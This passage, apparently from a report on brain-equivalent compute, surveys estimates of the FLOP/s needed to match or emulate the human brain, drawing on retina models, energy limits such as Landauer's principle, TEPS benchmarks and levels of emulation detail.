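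We don't know what share of the brain's work is classification, or how much more computing the classifier would need to match human reliability. If, for illustration, the share is 1% and human reliability takes 100 times the computing, the whole brain's figure is 10^15 FLOP/s. Changing both guesses by a factor of ten moves this estimate to 10^13 if both changes lower it, or 10^17 if both raise it, so the result depends more on the guesses than on the classifier.

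Carlsmith gives this method less weight than counting synapses and spikes, largely because researchers do not know exactly what the visual cortex does. He takes it as weak evidence that his range of 10^13 to 10^17 is not much too low. *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, which uses the same method, warns that the comparison does not give sharp bounds and cannot show whether another algorithm would do the same task with much less computation. Similar estimates from models of the auditory cortex and the cerebellum gave 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second.

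### Predicting the retina's spikes

Moravec estimated the computation needed to detect edges and motion. Neuroscientists have since attempted the harder task of predicting the spikes that ganglion cells send to the brain when an animal's retina is exposed to natural scenes. Carlsmith used two of their models, both artificial neural networks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained one on salamander cells in 2019, and Batty and colleagues trained the other on primate cells in 2017.

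The salamander model comes from the laboratory of Stephen Baccus, a neurobiologist at Stanford University. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020) describes how much computation it requires. The input is a patch of 50 by 50 pixels at 40 moments, 10 milliseconds apart. The first layer applies eight filters at each of 36 × 36 positions. Each filter covers 15 by 15 pixels at all 40 moments and takes about 18,000 operations to apply, so the layer takes 187 million. A second layer adds about 10 million, and the last, which produces the firing rate of one ganglion cell, adds about 11,000. The total is 197 million operations every 10 milliseconds, or about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s.

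Almost all this work happens in the first layer, which many ganglion cells can share. Baccus could easily imagine 2,500 cells sharing it, in which case each would need about 10^7 FLOP/s. Carlsmith used that figure and got 10^13 FLOP/s for a retina with a million ganglion cells. If only ten cells shared the network, about as many as in a typical experiment, the retina would need 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

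The primate model takes about 100,000 operations for every 0.83 milliseconds, or about 10^8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith was unsure how many cells one network could serve, so he assumed one cell per network, which gives 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina.

These two figures are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's. Sarpeshkar counted at least one multiplication per synapse about 12 times a second, which gives 10^10 FLOP/s or more for the retina. That estimate lies between Moravec's and the other two. The table shows how Carlsmith scaled the three retina figures up to a whole brain, in operations per second.

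| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | Moravec (retina: 10^9) | Salamander model (retina: 10^13) | Primate model (retina: 10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Weight or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |
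| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |

Most of the results from the network models are above 10^17, the top of the range that Carlsmith got by counting synapses and spikes. He regarded them as only weak evidence that the brain needs that much computation. He was very unsure how to extend the models to a whole retina, and the amount of computation they use depends on design choices, such as the size of the input, that nobody has shown to be necessary. Baccus also told Open Philanthropy that his group could probably simplify its model by building in some of the retina's known mechanisms.

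Carlsmith also compared the salamander model with an image classifier, EfficientNet-B2, which uses about half as many FLOP/s, even though typical classifiers process about 20 times as many pixels, in colour. Such a classifier probably does some of what the retina does, such as finding edges, and much that the retina doesn't. If so, the salamander model is a computationally inefficient way to get the retina's results.

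The gap between the network models and Moravec's estimate is itself a reason for doubt. If Moravec was right about how much computing it takes to detect edges and motion, everything he left out would have to take 10,000 to 100,000 times as much, which Carlsmith finds surprising. He suspects that the gap is partly due to a difference in task, since a program may need far more computing to reproduce a cell's exact spikes than to extract the same useful information from the image.

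### What the programs leave out

Moravec's estimate of computing power is almost certainly too low to cover everything the retina does. His calculation leaves out how the retina adjusts to light levels that vary by a factor of about a billion over a day. It also leaves out three things neuroscientists have found the retina can do: anticipate where a moving object will be, signal that an expected flash has failed to appear, and suppress vision during rapid eye movements.

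Some of these additions may require little computing power. Markus Meister, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019) that a model with three variables captures adaptation to light about 80% correctly. He expected the immediate processing of the image to take most of the computing in a full model of the retina.

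The spike-predicting models cover more of what the retina does, but they are incomplete too. The correlation between the salamander model's output and a cell's response is 85% to 90% of the correlation between the cell's responses to repeated showings of the same scene. When Baccus spoke to Open Philanthropy, his laboratory had not checked whether the model reproduced the correlations between different cells, and had done little testing in dim light. He also pointed out that a model could miss something as important as a tiger in the bushes and its average score might barely drop.

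E.J. Chichilnisky, who works on artificial retinas at Stanford, was more cautious. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky, January 23, 2020* (2020), he said the field was not that close to reproducing the retina's signals correctly. Humans have about 20 types of ganglion cell, and some may be harder to model than others. His laboratory had recorded about 50 billion spikes from about 500,000 ganglion cells, but he thought even this much data might not be enough, because the range of possible images is so large.

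The most direct test would be to replace a person's retina with a program and check whether they could see normally. Meister told Open Philanthropy that the retinal implants of the time left people functionally blind, but he blamed the electrodes rather than the computing. Each electrode stimulated many nerve fibres at once, so even a perfect program could not have sent the right signal down each fibre. The implants' failure is therefore not evidence of how much computing a retina needs.

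### Whether the rest of the brain is like the retina

Moravec and Bostrom both gave reasons why scaling up from the retina may overstate the computing power the brain needs. Carlsmith quotes Moravec's argument that because vision matters so much to survival, evolution may have packed more computing into the retina than into average tissue. Bostrom reasoned that evolution had probably optimised low-level tasks such as finding edges more thoroughly than higher thought, so the cortex should be at least as redundant as the retina.

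Meister was sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to get an upper limit for the brain. He told Open Philanthropy that there is nothing particularly simple about the retina, which probably has a hundred types of cell and uses almost every known neurotransmitter. Chichilnisky called the retina a reasonable starting hypothesis for the rest of the brain, but told Open Philanthropy that the data needed to settle how much detail a retina model requires were not yet available.

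Some differences could also make brain tissue take more computing to imitate than the retina. Signals in the retina travel mostly in one direction, while regions of the cortex send a lot of feedback to one another. Baccus told Open Philanthropy that this feedback might make the timing of spikes matter to within a millisecond. Models like his, which average over 10 milliseconds, would then be inadequate. Even so, he expected a model could track timing without simulating the cell's chemistry. He said "maybe" when asked whether a cortical neuron would take about as much computing to model as a retinal one.

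Learning is probably the most important difference. The retina adapts to light and to its surroundings, but researchers have looked for more sophisticated learning, such as storing images, and have not found it. A program that imitates the retina perfectly could therefore leave out most of the computation that learning requires elsewhere in the brain. Carlsmith considers this one of the clearest ways that even the highest retina-based estimates could be too low.

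### What a substitute program costs

Even if both assumptions hold, Moravec's 10^14 instructions per second is the computing power needed to replace the brain's neurons with efficient programs, each reproducing the combined output of about a thousand neurons without representing any of them individually. This allows 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec said was probably not enough to simulate an actual neuron. Izhikevich's simple neuron model needs 13 times as many, not counting synapses.

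Moravec explained that representing each neuron would take more computing, "maybe a lot", but would make the programming easier. With good models of neurons and a wiring diagram, a programmer could copy the network without knowing what any part of it was for.

In the 1990s, programmers had efficient substitutes for a few operations in early vision but little else in the brain. A network that could carry out 10^14 instructions per second would have met Moravec's estimate for matching the brain's function, but could still have been far too slow to emulate a brain neuron by neuron.

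## Limits from the brain's energy use and internal communication

Counting synapses and scaling up from the retina both require assumptions about what neurons compute. Researchers can partly avoid these assumptions by starting from physical quantities. Processing information takes energy, so the brain's power supply of about 20 watts limits how much processing it can do. Researchers can also compare how fast the brain moves signals from place to place with how fast a computer moves data.

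### The least energy it takes to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum energy a computer must release as heat when it erases one bit of information:

minimum energy per erased bit = kT ln 2

Here T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings, in kelvins. Boltzmann's constant, k, is about 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin and converts temperature into energy. The natural logarithm of 2, ln 2, is about 0.69. Physicists call this rule Landauer's principle.

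It follows from the second law of thermodynamics, which doesn't allow total entropy, a measure of how many states a system could be in, to fall. Erasing a bit of memory sets it to 0 whether it held 0 or 1, so two possible states become one and the memory's entropy falls. The surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the memory loses, and they gain it as heat.

Ordinary arithmetic erases bits as a side effect. You can't tell from the answer 7 whether a computer added 3 and 4 or 5 and 2, so a circuit that keeps only the answer has erased information.

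At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Carlsmith divides the brain's power by this figure:

20 joules per second ÷ 3 × 10^-21 joules per erasure ≈ 7 × 10^21 erasures per second

Cold air outside the head makes no difference, because the brain loses its heat to the blood and skull. The 20-watt figure is generous, since most estimates fall between 10 and 20 watts and perhaps 40% of the energy goes to upkeep instead of signalling. Correcting for both would lower the result by a factor of about three.

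Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, calculated 1.6 × 10^22 from the same 20 watts. He put the minimum at 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, which is what the formula gives with a base-10 logarithm instead of a natural one, so Carlsmith's figure is better.

There is also some doubt about whether the formula applies to a brain. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, of the Santa Fe Institute, told Carlsmith that Landauer's original version covers a simple case and that a rigorous calculation for the brain would take a large research project.

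### From erasures to FLOP/s

A standard FLOP takes two n-bit numbers and returns one n-bit number, so it erases at least n bits. With 8-bit numbers, an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform about 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Real circuits also erase intermediate results. The most efficient digital multiplier that Carlsmith cites erases 8n² bits, or 512 for an 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the total to about 10^19 FLOP/s. Existing machines are far less efficient. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) takes 10^12 FLOPs per joule as a realistic efficiency for AI hardware in 2026, and at that rate 20 watts would support only 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

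These calculations apply to a computer running on the brain's power supply. They limit the computing needed to match a brain only if the brain's own operations resemble FLOPs, and the brain might do something that erases few bits but takes many FLOPs to imitate. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs from the amount of mortar in the old one, which doesn't work if the old bridge is made of steel.

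Such operations are possible in principle. One example is splitting a large number into its two prime factors, which loses no information because the number and the pair of factors determine each other. More generally, a computer can do any calculation reversibly, without erasing anything, if it keeps enough information to run the calculation backwards. For example, an adder is reversible if it stores one of its inputs along with the answer. The extra memory and time this takes seem manageable, although researchers still disagree about some details.

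Carlsmith needs two more assumptions to get from erasures to a limit on FLOP/s. The smallest useful step in the brain must erase at least one bit on average, and one FLOP must be enough to imitate such a step. The physicists Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel both seemed to him to expect this. Riedel reasoned that perception discards most of what reaches the senses. Trillions of photons enter the eye, and the brain extracts an answer such as whether to dodge a rock to the left or the right. Kaplan argued that computing systems don't generally do much with a bit before erasing it. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, was less sure that erasure is the default, because brains might have relied on reversible mechanisms from the start if evolution had access to useful ones.

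Carlsmith finds the energy use of the brain's parts more convincing evidence. If matching the brain took more than one FLOP for every kT ln 2 of energy the brain uses, some of its parts would have to compute with almost no energy loss. Engineers find such hardware extremely difficult to build, and the known parts of the brain are nothing like it. A cortical spike uses 10^10 to 10^11 kT, and even one molecule of ATP releases about 25 kT. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computing as a FLOP. Since the brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 of them a second, that would cap the requirement at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

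Other experts pointed out that the brain wastes energy because it is warm, has large components, relies on diffusion and has to boost its signals above the noise. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, still thought it possible that some processes in the brain lose almost no energy. Carlsmith acknowledges that his energy argument barely relies on Landauer's principle. Without the step linking FLOPs to bit erasures, there is no particular reason to allow one FLOP per kT ln 2 instead of one per ATP molecule or one per spike. He nevertheless thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 below 10%.

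### How much the limit rules out

There is no evidence that the brain erases nearly as many bits as its energy use would allow. Sandberg used a study by Monteforte and Wolf to estimate how much information the brain loses. The study found that networks of simple model neurons lose roughly one bit per neuron per spike. With 100 billion neurons each firing once a second, the brain would lose about 10^11 bits a second. Erasing bits at that rate takes less than a billionth of a watt. The estimate relies on one simplified model, and Sandberg called the resulting bound very weak, but it shows how far below the limit the brain could be.

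The limit is more useful for ruling out the highest estimates. With 8,000 synapses per neuron, it allows each synapse about 8 million erasures a second. Running the Hodgkin–Huxley equations would take 1.2 million FLOP/s per synapse, so an ideal computer running on the brain's power would have only about seven erasures per FLOP, slightly too few for 8-bit arithmetic. If Carlsmith's two assumptions hold, a functional match can't require much more computation than this, and the 10^25 FLOP/s at the top of AI Impacts' list is far too high.

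An emulation that simulated the chemistry of every synapse could still need 10^25 FLOP/s, because the brain's power supply doesn't limit how much arithmetic it takes to simulate the brain in detail.

This upper limit does little to show whether the networks of the 1990s could have emulated a brain. It is about a thousand times the capacity that Hilbert and López found in all the world's general-purpose computers in 2007. A network that reached the limit could probably have done arithmetic fast enough, but a slower one might have been fast enough too, since the brain may compute less than the limit allows.

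Estimating energy use from computing power has the same weakness. The physicist Lawrence Krauss had argued that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would use more than 10 terawatts. At 25 billionths of a joule per operation, Sandberg's average for the computers then in use, Krauss's figure implies 4 × 10^20 operations per second, which is higher than most brain estimates. Sandberg objected that people can get any energy figure they like by choosing how many operations to assume.

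### What the brain spends on signals

Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, started from the energy a nerve impulse uses instead of the theoretical minimum. Many nerve fibres have a fatty coating called myelin, with a gap about every millimetre. The impulse jumps from one gap to the next, and each jump discharges the fibre's membrane, which the cell must then recharge. The membrane stores energy like a capacitor, so Merkle used the standard formula, where C is the capacitance of one gap and the coated stretch beside it, and V is the voltage:

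energy per jump = ½CV² = ½ × (9 × 10^-13 farads) × (0.11 volts)² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules

He took the brain's total power as 25 watts and allowed 10 watts for useful computation. Ten watts can power at most 2 × 10^15 jumps a second, so all the brain's impulses together can travel at most 2 × 10^15 millimetres a second.

Merkle then estimated how many synapses a signal crosses per millimetre. People can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, and crossing a synapse takes about one millisecond, so a signal can cross at most 100 synapses in that time. It travels roughly 100 millimetres, from the eye to the back of the brain and beyond. He concluded that a signal crosses about one synapse per millimetre, and that the brain can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 synapse operations a second.

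This conversion is the weakest part of the estimate, because it follows a single path and ignores branching. If 100 billion neurons each had 5,000 synapses spaced a millimetre apart, their fibres would be 500 million kilometres long. Even at a tenth of a micron thick, they would fill nearly four litres, but the brain's volume is about 1.5 litres. Synapses must therefore be much closer together, so an impulse must reach more of them per millimetre than Merkle allowed. But fibres without myelin use more energy per millimetre, as he noted, so the errors partly cancel.

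Sandberg reports a calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier that doesn't require measuring distance. It uses figures of 10^-10 joules for each spike and 10^-14 joules for each synaptic transmission. If 100 billion neurons fire once a second and 10^15 synapses each pass on one signal a second, the spikes use 10 watts and the synapses another 10. Even if the synapses used all 20 watts, they could make only 2 × 10^15 transmissions a second, the same as Merkle's limit.

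Merkle's limit is more than three million times lower than the one from Landauer's principle, mostly because a single jump uses about 1.7 million times the minimum energy for erasing a bit. However, Merkle's and Meier's limits apply to the number of signals, so converting them to FLOP/s requires an assumption about how many FLOPs each signal is worth. With Carlsmith's allowance of 1 to 100 for each arriving spike, 2 × 10^15 signals per second become 2 × 10^15 to 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The energy evidence therefore doesn't remove the largest uncertainty in the synapse count. Merkle gave a range of 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second after comparing his limit with a synapse count and an estimate from the retina.

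Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, divided the cortex's energy use between computation and communication, counting spikes as communication. By that definition, computation uses about 0.2 watts, and long-distance communication uses more than 20 times as much. They later raised their estimate of the ratio to 35.

Applying Landauer's principle to 0.2 watts instead of 20 lowers the limit a hundredfold, to about 7 × 10^19 erasures a second for the cortex. But this limit depends on how Levy and Calvert separated computation from communication. If spikes do some of the computing as well as carry its results, their 0.2 watts leaves out part of the energy used for computing.

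### Counting the links a computer can follow

If the brain spends most of its signalling energy on communication, arithmetic may be the wrong thing to compare. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) presented AI Impacts' alternative, which measures brains and computers in traversed edges per second (TEPS). The unit comes from Graph500, a supercomputer benchmark in which the computer builds and searches a very large random graph, a set of points joined by links called edges. The computer starts at one point, follows every link from there, then every link from the points it has reached, and so on. The score is the number of links it follows each second. The search involves little arithmetic, but the next link can lead to data anywhere in the machine, so the score depends mainly on how quickly the machine moves data.

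Nobody can run the benchmark on a brain. Grace instead treated the brain as a graph, with neurons as points and synapses as links, and counted each spike that crosses a synapse as following one link. She used 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses. Researchers haven't been able to measure how often synapses carry spikes, so she used the rate at which neurons fire, 0.1 to 2 times a second:

low: 1.8 × 10^14 × 0.1 = 0.18 × 10^14 TEPS

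high: 3.2 × 10^14 × 2 = 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

This calculation is the same multiplication as the synapse count with one operation per arriving spike, so it adds no new evidence about the brain, but it does change the test for the computer.

In 2015 the supercomputer Sequoia held the record, at 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS. Grace concluded that the brain was between one and thirty times as powerful as Sequoia. Renting that much performance would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. She guessed that prices would fall tenfold every four years, which would bring the cost to $100 an hour between about 2022 and 2029.

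In June 2025 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku held the record with 204 trillion TEPS, up from 139 trillion on an earlier Graph500 list, according to Electronics Media's *Supercomputer Fugaku retains first place worldwide in Graph500 rankings* (2025). Most of the gain must have come from software, because the earlier run already used nearly the whole machine. Later in 2025 NVIDIA announced a score of 410 trillion TEPS on a cluster of 8,192 of its H100 chips, about 18 times Sequoia's score.

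| System | TEPS | Compared with the low brain estimate | Compared with the high brain estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia, 2015 record | 2.3 × 10^13 | 1.3 times | 4% |
| Fugaku, June 2025 | 2.0 × 10^14 | 11 times | 32% |
| H100 cluster, late 2025 | 4.1 × 10^14 | 23 times | 64% |

By this measure, the fastest machine of 2015 was only just within the brain's estimated range, and the record from late 2025 was still below the top of that range. A 1990s network is therefore unlikely to have matched a brain in communication, even if it could do enough arithmetic.

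### Whether moving data is the better yardstick

Computers can use far less energy to do arithmetic than to fetch the numbers from memory. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives about 20 femtojoules (20 × 10^-15 joules) for adding two 32-bit numbers and about 1.3 nanojoules (1.3 × 10^-9 joules) for fetching them, roughly 64,000 times as much.

A program that imitates synapses has to fetch each synapse's weight from memory before adding it. For 10^15 arriving spikes a second, the additions alone would use 20 watts, the same as the whole brain. If each addition needed its own fetch at 1.3 nanojoules, the fetches would use 1.3 megawatts. Programmers can reduce this by storing related weights together and fetching them in blocks, but a count of FLOP/s does not include the energy used for fetching.

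TEPS measures communication but not the computation done at each link, so a synapse that needs one addition counts the same as one that needs a hundred operations. It also leaves out communication inside neurons and chemical signals that spread without crossing a particular synapse. The benchmark graphs have far fewer links per point than the brain. NVIDIA's had 2.2 trillion points and 35 trillion links, or about 16 links per point, while a neuron has thousands of synapses. The brain also has at least five times as many links in total, so a machine that can run the benchmark at the brain's speed may not have enough memory for a map of the brain.

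TEPS may also overstate how much traffic has to travel far. When a neuron fires, a simulation can send one message to each processor that holds some of the receiving synapses and distribute the signal there, instead of sending thousands of separate messages across the machine. Christiano estimates about 10^11 bytes a second of traffic between nearby neurons and only 10^9 across the whole brain. He allows about 10 bits per spike, enough to specify when it occurred within a given second to the nearest millisecond. Carlsmith reports this estimate but did not check it.

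A single V100, a graphics chip from 2017, exceeds both figures. It can move 10^12 bytes a second to and from its own memory and 3 × 10^11 to and from other chips. Christiano suggested that if we know only that two machines are comparable in communication, our best guess should be that they are comparable in computation too. A V100 performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so this reasoning would put the brain at 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

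Comparing memory gives the opposite result. If each of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses needs one byte, storing them requires about 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The estimate changes by a factor of thousands depending on which part of the chip has to match the brain.

AI Impacts converted TEPS into FLOP/s by a similar argument. Eight leading supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every TEPS, and applying that ratio to the brain gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But the ratio depends on how engineers design computers. Graphics chips do more arithmetic for each byte they move than older processors did, so basing the ratio on them would give a higher FLOP/s figure for the same brain. Carlsmith puts little weight on any of these conversions.

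A TEPS score also doesn't measure whether each signal arrives on time. A machine can score well by following many links at once, even if each one is slow. But a real-time emulation often has to deliver each spike within a few milliseconds, however high its total rate.

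## Why the estimates differ by many powers of ten

The synapse, retina and energy methods give estimates from about 10^12 to nearly 10^22 operations per second. Most of that spread comes from different assumptions about how much of the brain's biology the computer has to reproduce. Uncertain measurements explain only part of it, since researchers know the number of synapses and the average firing rate each to within a factor of about ten.

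### Levels of detail

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) makes this choice explicit. It gives a separate estimate of the computing power needed for each level of detail at which somebody might try to copy the human brain.

No single figure would do, because the definition of emulation does not fix how much detail a copy needs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes, "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". For example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. The definition rules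 out the diary model, but it leaves open whether an emulation can model only spikes or has to include proteins.

Participants in the workshop that led to the roadmap thought three levels were the most plausible. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reproduces the figures for these levels and the earliest years in which Sandberg and Bostrom expected a million dollars to buy enough computing power. Each figure in the per-neuron column is the total divided by 100 billion.

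| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | FLOP/s per neuron | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, commodity trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | When each neuron fires and how strongly each synapse passes the signal on | 10^18 | 10^7 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and ion currents in many separate parts of each neuron | 10^22 | 10^11 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of chemicals in those parts as well | 10^25 | 10^14 | 2044 | 2087 |

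Simulating a single neuron at the metabolome level takes as much computing power as Moravec allowed for the whole brain. Going from simulating spikes to simulating chemistry multiplies the total by ten million, and on these trends the hardware would take another 25 to 45 years to arrive. The roadmap's estimates range from 10^15 FLOP/s to 10^30 FLOP/s, with the highest for levels that also follow the cell's proteins.

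The spiking figure in the table matches the work of updating 10^15 synapses once every millisecond, which takes 10^18 updates a second. The electrophysiology figure is enough for about eight patches of membrane per synapse, each running the Hodgkin–Huxley equations at 1.2 million FLOP/s. Both figures measure how much computation a given description of the brain would require, and neither depends on new knowledge about how the brain computes.

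### The step from simple neurons to ion channels

The simplest spiking model in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It stores one changing number, the voltage across the cell's membrane. At each time step the program lets some of the voltage leak away, adds any new input, and checks whether the result reaches a threshold. If it does, the neuron spikes and the voltage returns to its resting value. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, this takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond.

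The Hodgkin–Huxley model also computes why the voltage changes. It has separate currents for sodium, potassium and leakage, and extra variables for how far the sodium and potassium channels are open. The rates at which the channels open and close depend on the voltage, so the program has to recalculate them as it goes. Using Izhikevich's count of 1,200 operations per millisecond, the totals for 100 billion neurons are:

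integrate-and-fire: 4 to 40 × 1,000 milliseconds × 10^11 neurons = 4 × 10^14 to 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s

Hodgkin–Huxley: 1,200 × 1,000 milliseconds × 10^11 neurons = 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s

The Hodgkin–Huxley count is 30 to 300 times the simple model's, and ion channels account for only some of the difference. The Hodgkin–Huxley count is based on ten time steps per millisecond, because the channel variables change quickly during a spike. If the simple model needs one step per millisecond, the shorter steps account for a factor of ten.

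Numerical accuracy can affect the estimate as much as biology. Izhikevich's own two-variable model takes 10 to 40 operations per millisecond in a coarse simulation, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that higher accuracy or smaller steps can raise this to hundreds or thousands. At that point the model has lost its advantage over Hodgkin–Huxley. Studies comparing the models disagree about which needs the least computation for a given accuracy.

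Estimates at this level are also easy to get wrong. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) multiplies 10^9 FLOP/s, its figure for a fruit fly's brain with very simple neurons, by 1.2 million, the FLOP/s for one Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, and gets 1.2 × 10^15. But the 1.2 million should be multiplied by the number of neurons, not by the whole network's operations per second. A fruit fly has roughly 100,000 neurons, so one Hodgkin–Huxley model per neuron would take about 1.2 × 10^11 FLOP/s, a ten-thousandth of the published figure. The published figure would be right only if each neuron had to be modelled as about 10,000 separate patches.

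Modellers sometimes divide neurons into patches called compartments. Each compartment has its own voltage and channels, and current flows between neighbours. This lets a model reproduce events that a single voltage can't represent, such as a spike that stays within one branch of a dendrite. Published models have used from a few compartments to thousands. Using five per neuron raises the Hodgkin–Huxley total for a human brain to 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and using 1,000 raises it to 1.2 × 10^20. Zanichelli and colleagues say that two to five may be enough in many situations, but they take this from Carlsmith, so the two reports aren't independent evidence for it.

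### Synapses and the choice of schedule

These totals leave out the synapses, which often take more computing than the neurons do. A synapse can be modeled as a fixed number that the program adds to the receiving neuron's input. A more realistic model produces a current that rises and then fades, weakens after recent activity, or switches between several receptor states. The most detailed models follow the transmitter as it diffuses across the gap, but these are usually too slow to simulate more than one synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues found far less published work on how much computing synapse models need than on how much neuron models need, although the figure for one synapse is multiplied by 10^14 or more.

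How often the program updates each synapse affects the estimate even more. A time-based program updates every synapse at every step, typically every 0.1 milliseconds, while an event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. At one spike a second, estimates based on the two methods could differ by a factor of 10,000, even if they used the same biological facts and the same synapse model.

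Simulating event by event doesn't always give the full saving. Hodgkin–Huxley neurons change continuously, which makes them hard to simulate this way, and when a network has many spikes at once, the program spends a good deal of time keeping track of them. Zanichelli and colleagues still expect a saving of several orders of magnitude for a brain with five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, because the program can handle the synapses by events even if it runs the neurons continuously.

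### The case for more detail

The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* (2002) that models of the mind wrongly treat the brain as an electrical device. Proteins process information inside neurons, and hormones and other chemical messengers change how groups of neurons respond. If this chemistry does part of the brain's computing, an estimate based only on counting spikes leaves that part out.

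Tim Dettmers, a machine learning researcher, made a similar case for processing inside the neuron in *The Brain vs Deep Learning* (2015). He estimated about 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain by analogy, comparing the processing in a single neuron to that of a small image-recognition network. Beniaguev and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the output of a model cortical neuron. Their network leads to almost the same total, 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, but this is only an upper bound.

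The estimates differ partly because nobody knows which parts of the biology an emulation can safely leave out. Zanichelli and colleagues list electrical synapses, particular proteins, glia and slow chemical messengers among the features whose importance researchers poorly understand. Even the more demanding of their two human-brain scenarios omits glia and the slow messengers. It also omits the lasting changes in synapses that store memories, so the emulation could not form new memories and within a day would stop behaving as the original person would. The scenario therefore underestimates the computing power needed for whole brain emulation in the full sense by at least the amount that learning requires.

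### Replies to the case for detail

Chemistry can matter without having to be simulated molecule by molecule. Researchers can study a channel in detail once, measure how quickly it opens at each voltage, and put the result into a simpler model as a few numbers. Zanichelli and colleagues expect molecular dynamics, the simulation of individual atoms, to contribute in this way. They don't expect anyone to run a brain with it, because even the fastest hardware can simulate only a few microseconds of activity, and channels take milliseconds or longer to act. Simulating even a single neuron at that level is already infeasible.

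This reply works if a few numbers capture the chemistry. It works well for a channel that always responds the same way to the same voltage, but is less convincing for Thagard's hormones and messengers, which change those numbers. A model would have to track those chemicals too, although it might track one concentration for a region of tissue rather than billions of separate molecules.

The brain's randomness also limits how much detail can matter. A neuron responds a little differently each time an experimenter repeats the same stimulus. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed that an emulation may depart from the original as long as the departures are smaller than this natural variation. The exact path of one molecule almost certainly has a smaller effect than that. The standard is harder to apply to intermediate features, such as the timing of a spike within a dendrite, because researchers would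 have to measure how large their effects are.

*The case for emulating insect brains* called integrate-and-fire neurons "almost certainly too far simplified" for a realistic insect brain. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a model that Shiu and colleagues have since built from the fruit fly's wiring diagram, with about 100,000 integrate-and-fire neurons and 50 million synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that models of this kind correctly predicted how feeding and grooming circuits respond. So an accurate wiring diagram with very simple neurons can reproduce at least some of what a brain does.

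That falls well short of showing that the missing detail is unnecessary. Feeding and grooming are a small part of a fly's behaviour, and flies depend much less than people do on long-term learning. Different circuits can also produce the same activity, so a model that matches the recordings it was checked against may still fail in a new situation.

Better tests will need better recordings. No one has yet recorded every spike from even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. In ZAPBench, one of the most advanced benchmarks, models predict 30 seconds of activity in more than 70,000 neurons of a larval zebrafish, but the recordings have only one sample a second, so a model could do well without getting any individual spike right. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same small animals, and then find out which details a model needs.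 Until someone does this, the choice between 10^18 and 10^25 is largely a matter of judgement.

### Collections and expert opinion

One way to handle such a wide range is to take the median of many estimates. The AI Impacts list that runs from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s has a median of 10^18. Its highest estimate matches Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for the metabolome, and its median matches their figure for a spiking network. The list combines estimates of what a functional match would take with estimates for emulations at several levels, so its median depends on how many of each kind people published and isn't the most likely value of any one quantity.

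AI Impacts (2015) gives a range that extends to 10^28 FLOP/s, but warns that its researchers had not reviewed the individual estimates, some of which did not look credible to them. One of its low estimates comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. He compared AI systems with the parts of the brain that perform similar narrow tasks, and concluded that machines with about 10^15 FLOP/s exceed the brain's basic functional capacity.

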